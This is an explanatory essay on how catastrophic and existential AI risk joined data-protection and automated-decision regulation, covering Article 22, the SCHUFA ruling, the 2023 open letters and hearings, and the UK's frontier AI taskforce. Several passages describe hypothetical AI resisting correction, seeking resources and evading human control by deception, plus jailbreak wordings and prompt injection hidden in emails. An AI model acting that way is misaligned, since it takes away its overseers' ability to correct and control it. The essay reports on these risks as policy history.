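# How catastrophic and existential AI risk entered regulatory agendas built around data and automated decisions

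## Data, automated decisions and extinction risk before 2023

Regulators first dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of personal data. In the 1970s, governments in Europe and North America began to pass laws on how companies and public bodies could collect and use information about people. When software later started to use that information to grant loans, rank job applicants or set welfare payments, the officials in charge of those laws took on the software too. They dealt with present harms, meaning those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, privacy violations and wrongful decisions about individuals. Meanwhile, a few philosophers, scientists and donors studied catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or very large damage, and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Their work had almost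 no place in regulation until 2023. Within about a year, governments were writing rules and founding institutes to address these risks.

### Article 22 and the automated decision

In automated decision-making, software wholly or largely makes a decision about a person, such as whether they get a loan, a job or a benefit. France's data protection act of 1978 limited decisions based on a computerised profile of someone's personality, and the European Union (EU)'s data protection directive of 1995 gave people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), replaced the directive and keeps the right in Article 22.

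Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records or political opinions.

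Independent public bodies called data protection authorities enforce these rules. They take complaints from individuals, can order a company to change its practices, and can fine it up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover. Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but the United Kingdom has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*.

### A credit score in court

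A dispute over a German credit score shows how the right works. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on it in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). Article 22 had applied since 2018, but Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) pointed out that this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret it. SCHUFA, the company in the case, supplies banks and other firms with scores that estimate how likely a person is to do a certain thing, here repay a loan. It calculates a score by placing the person in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did.

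A lender turned down a woman whom the judgment calls OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were false. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not tell her which facts went into the score or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its customers, and that they made the decisions. In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection authority of Hesse, the German state that passed the world's first data protection law in 1970. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA's calculation was already a decision under Article 22.

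A good deal hung on the answer. If only the lender had decided, SCHUFA owed OQ no account of its logic, because under the GDPR that duty falls on whoever makes the automated decision. The lender could not have given her an account either, since it had received a number and did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at it. The CJEU judges saw a gap in legal protection here and read the article so as to close it. They went through its conditions one by one:

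- There must be a decision. The judges took the word broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed this of SCHUFA's calculation.
- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. Here the judges relied on a finding of the Wiesbaden court, that a bank which receives too low a score refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

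Where a score plays such a determining role, they concluded, establishing the score is itself the decision.

This brought SCHUFA's scoring under a prohibition that applies whether or not any individual invokes it. One of the exceptions might still permit the scoring. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to assess whether the German provision on scoring is a valid authorisation, as the Court's press office explained in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the provision governs the use of a score and does not mention its calculation. Even with a valid authorisation, people in OQ's position have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to human review.

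The protection covers only scores on which lenders draw heavily, so a bank that gives real weight to other information can argue that Article 22 does not apply to the score. More than five years passed between OQ's complaint and the judgment, and the authority responsible for enforcing her rights had sided with the company. Still, she could point to a refused loan and a calculation behind it, the law gave her a right to complain, and she could take the authority to court when it rejected her complaint.

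### Big data and civil rights in the United States

The United States has no general statute like the GDPR, and the subject came up there through a controversy over surveillance. In a January 2014 speech on reforming signals intelligence (the interception of communications), President Barack Obama asked his counselor John Podesta to examine within 90 days how large-scale data analysis was affecting government, business and private life. Podesta's group reported in May, in the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), and identified discrimination, including unintentional discrimination, as a problem alongside privacy. The White House's fact sheet, *Big Data and Privacy Working Group Review* (2014), named housing, employment and credit as the areas where discrimination threatened existing civil rights protections. PBS covered the concern about discrimination five days before the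 report appeared, in *White House says big data could be used to discriminate against Americans* (2014).

Civil rights organisations had pressed the point. In *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American coalition, recalled joining with 13 other groups in 2014. Podesta's group cited the coalition's principles for big data when describing the fear of "digital redlining". In redlining, banks drew lines around neighbourhoods, often Black or Latino ones, and refused to lend there. An algorithm with no data on race can do much the same thing if it uses addresses, because they stand in for race.

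Employers use a federal database called E-Verify to check that new staff may legally work, and a 2009 evaluation found that the system at first wrongly failed to confirm 0.3 percent of citizens and 2.1 percent of non-citizens. Initial mismatch rates later fell for both groups. Podesta's group worried more about what they could not measure. The law already covered ordinary credit scores, letting consumers see their files, correct errors and learn when a report had counted against them. But data companies had begun to sell many other scores, such as ratings of a person's job security or suitability as a tenant, which these protections often did not cover.

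The group also doubted the main tool of privacy law, "notice and consent", under which a company tells people what it will collect and they agree. It suggested that, with so many sensors and so much reuse of data, regulators might have to pay more attention to how companies use data than to how they collect it. Its formal proposals were more modest. EPIC's *White House Publishes Report on "Big Data and Future of Privacy"* (2014) lists six recommendations. Five concern privacy, data breaches, student data and electronic communications, and the sixth, on discrimination, asks for more technical expertise.

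The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, argued that existing statutes already covered a good part of the problem. Its *Big Data* (2016) discussed companies that predict creditworthiness from someone's postcode, social media use or shopping history. If a firm sells such predictions for decisions on credit, jobs, insurance or housing, the Fair Credit Reporting Act can apply to it as it does to a traditional credit bureau. When the act applies, the firm must take care over accuracy and let people correct mistakes. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may not offer single people worse terms than married people, even if the data show that single people repay less often. A lender that relies on postcodes may also break this act without intending to discriminate if the practice disproportionately harms one ethnic group and the lender either has no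 legitimate business need for it or could meet that need in a less harmful way. Article 22 concerns how a decision about one person was made, whereas this American test compares results between groups, so a company can fail it even with a human in charge of every decision.

In May 2016 the White House (2016) returned to the subject in a report with case studies on credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice. In a post reprinted by The Living Library as *Big Risks, Big Opportunities*, the officials who announced the report wrote that it was meant to identify issues and prompt conversation, and that it did not offer remedies.

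When Senator Ron Wyden (2019) introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019, he told the Senate that algorithms could now determine whether Americans got a job or a mortgage, or went to jail, and he credited "a flood of news reports and investigations" with bringing the problem to light. His bill would have had the FTC require companies to assess their sensitive algorithms for accuracy, bias, discrimination, privacy and security, and to correct any problems they found. Companies would have had to do this before anyone complained, which neither the credit laws nor Article 22 quite requires. The bill died in the Senate's commerce committee, as LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) records. Senators tried again with the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023), which also covered "augmented critical decision processes", where software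 assists a decision but does not make it alone. That bill did not become law either. By 2023, the same concern with decisions about individuals had shaped the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act and the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

### Existential risk as a field of study

Accounts of the other body of work usually start with *Existential Risks*, a 2002 article in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. By this definition, a war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. The distinction matters to those who draw it because they count the loss of all future generations as part of the harm. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher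 Toby Ord gave a rough personal estimate of about one in ten for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century.

AI entered this literature through an argument that Bostrom set out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. If developers built a system more capable than people at most intellectual work, and its goal differed somewhat from the one they intended, it would therefore have reason to gather resources and resist correction. The outcome would be loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. Others in the field worried more about misuse, for instance by someone seeking help to design a pathogen. Sceptics replied that no such systems existed and that nobody knew how to build them, and in 2015 the computer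 scientist Andrew Ng compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The people who took the argument seriously worked mostly in universities and charities. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, and its researchers covered engineered pandemics and environmental collapse as well as AI. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in the United States in 2014, did more campaigning. In January 2015 it published an open letter on research priorities for AI, and Elon Musk gave it 10 million dollars for research grants. In 2017 its conference at Asilomar, California, produced 23 non-binding principles, one of which calls for planning against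 "catastrophic or existential risks".

Before 2023, governments knew of warnings about extinction risk from AI but mostly set them aside. The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016, considered superintelligent AI and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little impact on current policy. In its 2021 *National AI Strategy*, the British government said it took the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously, but it attached no legal duty to the statement. In December 2022, Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess global catastrophic risks, including those from emerging technologies. Data protection authorities had no obvious part in these efforts. An authority such as the one in Hesse has power over the processing of personal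 data, but its remit does not cover whether an AI model might help somebody make a weapon.

### The two kinds of rule compared

Almost no binding rules on catastrophic AI risk existed before 2023, so the right-hand column of the table below describes the kind that governments wrote from that year on. Many of these rules concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Several use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), above which a legal duty or presumption applies.

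| | Automated decisions about people | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule governs | The use of personal data or software to decide on credit, work, housing or benefits | The development and release of the most capable models, largely regardless of the eventual use |
| Whom it protects | The person who faces the decision, and groups with protection against discrimination | The public at large, including people who never deal with the developer |
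| What evidence is available | Individual cases, error rates, differences in outcome between groups | Capability tests, incidents short of catastrophe, expert argument and forecasts |
| What triggers a duty | A significant decision about someone, or the processing of their data | Training computation above a threshold, or a dangerous capability |
| Who enforces | Data protection authorities, consumer and civil rights agencies, courts | Central AI offices or state attorneys general; safety institutes generally test models without powers of enforcement |
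| What remedy exists | Access, correction, human review, a new decision, sometimes compensation | Mostly prevention: safety plans, reports, corrective orders and fines |

The two kinds of rule differ most in the rows on evidence and remedy. A regulator of credit scores can wait for complaints and learn from them, because a wrongful refusal does limited damage and a lender can usually reverse it. Nobody can learn from an extinction, and a fine after a mass-casualty event would do little for the victims. Rules on catastrophe therefore have to take effect before the harm, based on indirect evidence that experts dispute. They also depend heavily on what developers disclose, because developers have the models and run most of the tests. OQ had this problem with SCHUFA's trade secrets, but she at least knew that a lender had refused her.

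The same software can fall under both kinds of rule. If a bank used a frontier model to assess loan applications, the developer would have duties because of the model's capability, and the bank would have other duties because of the lending decision.

### How a problem gets onto the agenda

A regulatory agenda is the set of problems that officials and legislators are actively working on at a given time. It is short, and a problem does not get onto it just by being serious. Political scientists have several tools for explaining which problems reach the agenda.

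The best-known account of agenda setting comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (2013), first published in 1984. Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that in this model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon divided politics into three streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that people have come to see as calling for action, often after a shocking event. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and the balance of power. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity to join the three streams,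 and a stalled proposal can suddenly advance.

The American review of 2014 fits this framework fairly well. A surveillance controversy made data a problem for the president, who needed a response, and civil rights groups already had principles, which had little to do with spying. But the framework is loose enough to fit many outcomes after the fact. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most policy windows close before anyone uses them, and that Kingdon's original analysis covered only the US federal government. For London or Brussels, the framework is therefore a guide to what to look for (who had a proposal ready, and what event gave them an audience), but the evidence has to come from each case.

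Framing means describing a problem in a way that suggests its cause, who is responsible and what should be done. The sociologist Erving Goffman named the idea in *Frame Analysis* (1974), and the communication scholar Robert Entman defined it roughly this way in a 1993 article, *Framing*. OQ's refused loan could be framed in several ways, each suited to a different law. It could be a problem of false data, which calls for correction, of a secret formula, which calls for disclosure, or of bias against people like her, which calls for a comparison between groups.

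A venue is the institution that handles a problem, such as a privacy regulator, a security agency or an international summit. People who want a different decision often take the problem to a different venue. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones showed in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that venue and framing depend closely on each other. While a small circle of officials and friendly congressional committees controlled American civilian nuclear power, they treated it as a technology to promote. Opponents who got little hearing there went to the courts, state regulators and other committees, where safety counted for more, and the industry's position weakened.

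The last of these tools comes from *Beyond Continuity* (2005), in which Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen described several ways that institutions change gradually. In layering, legislators add new rules or bodies while keeping the old ones. In displacement, new arrangements replace existing ones. In drift, a rule stays on the books but nobody updates it as circumstances change. Drift makes it hard to test the claim by critics of the new agenda that attention to catastrophic risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. A data protection authority can keep all its legal powers and still lose staff, money and the interest of ministers, so a list of the statutes in force would not show whether the critics are right.

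## The letters, hearings and networks of 2023

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where the previous model had scored in about the bottom tenth. The company declined to publish the model's size or training data. Over the next four months, people who had worried about existential risk for years gained an audience among legislators and ministers.

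### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute acted first, with an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and dated 22 March. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023). More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

The signatories asked all AI laboratories, rather than any particular official, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI*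 (2023) that the proposed pause was not a ban on all AI research or on products already on sale.

Loss of control was one of several dangers listed in the letter, along with propaganda and the automation of jobs. Its notes cite both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who soon objected publicly to the letter.

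The letter also made longer-term demands for new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. On 12 April, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) expanded on these. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI report*, listed its seven recommendations, including compulsory third-party audits, control of access to computing power, and national AI agencies. Legislators who read about the letter in late March could therefore have a programme to work from three weeks later.

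The companies did not pause, and on 30 May the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". In September it claimed in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". That is the organiser's own assessment, and several other events that spring could have had the same effect.

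### Hinton's resignation and the Senate hearing

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technique behind systems like GPT-4. He had not signed the pause letter. He spoke to a newspaper rather than to officials and proposed no bill or agency. He thought companies should not scale these systems up further until they knew whether they could control them, and he hoped leading scientists would work together on ways to do so.

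Two weeks later, on 16 May, the US Senate held a hearing on rules for AI. The venue was the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired, so the new subject arrived in a room that belonged to the older one. There were three witnesses:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence. He also wanted safety standards, with tests for dangerous capabilities such as a model's ability to copy itself, and independent audits.
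- Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked for rules on particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. She preferred to build on existing regulators.
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for medicines, and a new agency.

Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered mostly about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had not said what he feared most, and Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. Much of the rest of the hearing dealt with elections, copyright and privacy, as the senators tried to work out what kind of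 problem they faced. Extinction was a small part of the discussion. Licensing got much more attention, including from Altman, whose company would need a licence.

### One sentence on extinction

Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 24 May. Six days later all three signed a much shorter warning. The signatories held that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy charity in San Francisco. David Krueger, then a researcher at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree to it than to a long letter.

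Hinton and Bengio signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, AI professors from Chinese universities, and experts on pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. None of Meta's leaders signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Australia's ABC in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

The statement contains no request to a particular government. In the press release, Hendrycks spoke of guardrails, institutions and international cooperation like that on nuclear war. The center added that the harms AI already causes also needed attention. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the pause letter, which would have stopped their work for six months. They could sign the extinction statement without changing anything they were doing. This made a very broad coalition possible, but it also makes the signatures weak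 evidence of which rules the signatories would accept.

### "Frontier AI Regulation"

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) published the most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*, in July. They define frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. For example, such a model might let a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, spread tailored disinformation, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks or evade human control by deception.

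The definition says "could" because the rules were meant to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. According to the paper, the models in use at the time did not yet appear to have such capabilities. The paper suggested a compute threshold as a first way to pick out the models concerned, and cited one estimate of 10^26 floating-point operations, perhaps more than any developer had used by then.

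According to the paper, most existing and proposed AI rules apply to the setting in which someone uses a system, such as policing or critical infrastructure. That works when the regulator can identify the users, such as a bank using credit scores. The paper gives three reasons why this approach would fail for frontier models, which would therefore need their own rules.

Developers may not know what a model can do. Its average error on its training task falls fairly smoothly as they add computation and data, but particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can improve abruptly, though other researchers dispute this. Users also find new abilities after release by having the model reason step by step or giving it a search engine, and nobody can test for every possible task beforehand.

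Even a known danger is hard to block. Users have found wordings that get around a model's refusals, and attackers can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and follow. The same output may also be harmless or harmful depending on facts outside the model, such as whether a company or a propagandist asked for it.

Finally, models can spread beyond the companies that develop them, because running a model costs far less than the tens of millions of dollars spent training it. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted it on public websites within a week. A rule that applies only to regulated companies in sensitive sectors would not cover the people who downloaded the model.

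From this the authors conclude that regulation has to start during development and continue after release. They propose three building blocks:

- Standards. Experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would develop safety standards that could later become law. The authors' own first set would have developers assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, decide on release according to the assessed risk, and repeat the assessment when new information appears.
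- Registration and reporting. Developers would tell regulators about their models and how they build them, voluntarily at first or under a legal duty. Audits and protection for whistleblowers would give regulators other ways to find out.
- Compliance. The mildest option is voluntary certification, which the authors consider insufficient. A supervisory authority could fine developers or bar them from the market. The strictest option is a licence, either to release a model widely, as with medicines, or even to develop one, as with experimental aircraft in the United States.

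Anderljung and colleagues are more cautious about licensing than Altman was in his Senate testimony. They think it is warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warn that requiring a licence for the systems of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified. They also admit that regulation can strengthen established companies, and that a regulator with too little expertise may end up serving the industry. They say present risks need urgent attention as well.

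Of the paper's 24 authors, four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. Others worked at universities, a law firm, and think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper carries a notice that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer. Still, employees of companies that the rules would bind helped draft the proposal, and in 2023 few people elsewhere knew the models as well.

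### Fellows and their funder

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises an October 2023 Politico report on another link between the specialists and Congress. Politico found that Open Philanthropy, which manages money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led work on AI legislation with the majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow, as did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics told Politico that the network was steering Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain companies sooner.

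The arrangement is legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofit organisations pay for staff in Congress and the executive branch. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes as training people with technology expertise and helping them find one- or two-year placements in government. Open Philanthropy records a grant of $2,869,940 in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared, for that year's class of an earlier fellowship. It lists both AI and biosecurity among the grant's purposes. For comparison, Lazzaro puts the federal lobbying of five large technology companies in 2022, on all subjects, at nearly $69 million.

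In December 2025, Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that Open Philanthropy, the funder, had been bothered by its press coverage, especially by Politico's critical stories. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats by November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

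Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked. It is much harder to show that a fellow changed a senator's mind or the text of a bill, because a senator who already worries about AI is more likely to want a fellow who knows about it.

### Who wrote about AI in Swedish newspapers

Washington was unusual in having the companies, funders and legislators all close at hand. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied Sweden, where they were not, and asked who led the AI debate before and after ChatGPT. They searched a Swedish press archive for opinion pieces from January 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 of 318 that were really about it. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided the texts between them and, without seeing the writers' names, decided whether each text's argument centred on a risk. Concrete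 problems of the present or near future counted as short-term risks, and hypothetical or existential ones as long-term risks.

Of the 74 pieces, 32 had no risk at their centre, 31 focused on a short-term risk and 11 on a long-term one. The number of pieces published rose sharply from January 2023, mostly because of those on short-term risk. Academics wrote 31 pieces, more than any other group, including 8 of the 11 on long-term risk. Politicians wrote none of those 11 and mostly did not discuss risk. The computer scientists among the academics wrote either about short-term risk or about no risk at all. The academics who wrote about long-term risk were mathematicians, philosophers, economists and a few others, and one mathematician wrote four of the pieces.

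The sample is small, the counts for some groups of authors do not add up exactly, and each text seems to have had only one reader, so nobody checked whether a second reader would agree. One of the study's authors had also written two of the pieces, which a colleague classified. The main pattern is still clear enough despite these problems. Academics were ahead of politicians in Sweden's public argument, and the arrival of ChatGPT brought more writing about present harms than about extinction. But opinion pages are only one influence on a regulatory agenda, and Sweden's main AI rules were being written in Brussels.

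### Four explanations

Observers have offered four main explanations for the change in 2023. All four can be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should observe if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in capabilities | Attention rises soon after major releases, in many countries at once, and officials worry about things the new models can do | Officials worry mainly about things the models cannot yet do |
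| Persuasion by respected scientists | Officials change position after warnings from experts with little to gain, and cite them | Similar warnings had no effect earlier, or the experts disagree |
| Organised philanthropy | Funded groups have staff and proposals ready before the public takes notice, and offices with funded staff adopt those proposals | Offices without such staff act in the same way |
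| Industry interest | Companies back rules that suit them, especially on future models, and resist rules on their current products | Companies oppose the new rules, or split over them |

A jump in capabilities can explain why legislators wanted to talk about AI in the spring of 2023, but it explains much less well why some of them ended up talking about catastrophe. The timing does support a link to capabilities. The pause letter came eight days after GPT-4 and used that model as its dividing line, and the number of opinion pieces in Sweden rose within weeks of ChatGPT's release. But a capable chatbot does not by itself direct anyone's attention to extinction. OpenAI reported at the time that testers had checked before release whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and had found it ineffective at this. Ordinary users saw a program that wrote fluently and sometimes made things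 up.

Hinton and Bengio gave the extinction statement more authority than a charity alone would have, and Hinton was hard to dismiss as a salesman because he had given up a position at Google to speak. But scientists had issued warnings for years. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, published a book on the problem of control in 2019, and governments did little about it. Experts also disagreed in 2023. LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award and Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the fear of extinction, and Swedish computer scientists left the subject to other disciplines. The scientists who spoke out in 2023 probably mattered because the public had just seen ChatGPT.

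The best evidence that philanthropy had an influence is how much it had already funded. Open Philanthropy had paid for a fellowship before ChatGPT, and it had also funded the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where the corresponding author of *Frontier AI Regulation* worked. This is what we would expect from Kingdon's account of policy windows. The evidence that fellows had an influence is weaker. Horizon's 2023 class started work that summer, according to a notice that the Daily Caller News Foundation reproduced, so its members could not have shaped the May hearing from inside Congress, although earlier fellows might have. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on donors other than Open Philanthropy, and Altman could ask for licensing without a fellow's help. A good test, which Politico's reporting does not provide, would compare similar offices with and without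 fellows, before and after the placements.

Altman's actions fit the industry's interest quite well. He invited rules on the strongest models while OpenAI lobbied in Brussels against treating its general-purpose systems as high-risk, and a company with money and lawyers can obtain a licence more easily. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked for such companies, also saw the danger that rules would favour incumbents. But the companies did not all take the same position. IBM asked for rules on how AI is used, Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and Altman told the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source developers. The idea that AI might end humanity also predates the industry's interest in it, since Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the year before OpenAI was founded. The companies could still influence which remedy legislators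 heard about first in 2023, and a licence for future models would burden OpenAI less than the moratorium that the Future of Life Institute had wanted in March.

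## The United Kingdom: from a sector-based white paper to a safety institute

On 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter, the British government published a plan for AI that involved no new law or regulator. By the end of the year it had hosted an international summit on the dangers of the most capable models and opened a state institute to test them. Over the same period, however, it was moving to loosen the law on automated decisions.

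### Five principles and existing regulators

British ministers use white papers to explain what they intend to do before they draft a bill. The UK government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. Nobody would have a legal duty to follow these principles at first. Ministers expected to require regulators to "have due regard" to them later, when Parliament had time, but might drop this step if the voluntary version worked.

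The government wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Its white paper gave the example of a fictional company, AI Fairness Insurance Limited, that sets premiums with an algorithm and struggles to work out how data protection, equality, consumer and financial law apply to it. Under the plan, the company could expect joint guidance from the regulators concerned, including the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority. Another example was a lender whose AI tool learns from biased data and offers people different terms according to race or gender. The white paper's concerns were much the same as those of Podesta's group in Washington nine years earlier.

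The white paper does mention existential risk, in a box about dangers outside any one regulator's remit. A central unit in government would monitor these, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and a partner institute called this encouraging. Ministers judged that specific regulatory action on foundation models would be "premature" and might stifle innovation. But they asked for views on measuring the computation used to train a model, and raised the possibility of a legal duty to report models over a certain size.

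In March 2023, the government was already concerned about catastrophic AI risk and had a possible instrument for addressing it, but it was only keeping both under review. Over the next eight months, ministers made them top priorities and reassigned them to other people.

### A taskforce changes its purpose

The white paper also mentions a Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had announced that month in an update of its foreign and defence strategy. The taskforce was to build British capability in foundation models and help the country benefit from them. Ministers described it as a way to support industry and create opportunities, and did not mention any particular role in preventing catastrophe.

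The taskforce's role had grown by 24 May, when Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. With an initial £100 million, it would now develop approaches to AI safety as well as improve public services. The joint statement from the meeting, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak put his name to this wording six days before the extinction statement, so he cannot have first adopted it because of that statement. The three executives he met may have influenced him more.

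In June, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair. Hogarth had warned in the Financial Times in April against a race to build "God-like AI". The taskforce answered directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, unlike the regulators in the white paper. Sunak had begun to move past the white paper while officials were still collecting comments on it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, a response to the white paper from a London think tank that works on extreme risks, noted how much had happened since March, including heightened concern about "societal-scale risks from AI".

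In September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The word "frontier" was already contentious. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had formed an industry body and defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, called "frontier" a "moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. He was right about the companies' definition, which excluded every model already on sale. The government's definition was wider. Matt Clifford, another investor and Sunak's representative for the summit, wrote in *What does the future of AI look like?* that it covered models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones.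 That includes the best models already on sale but leaves out the simpler software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers.

### How the organisers drew the summit's scope

Sunak held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the summit to two dangers from frontier AI. One was misuse, for example to get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and the other was loss of control.

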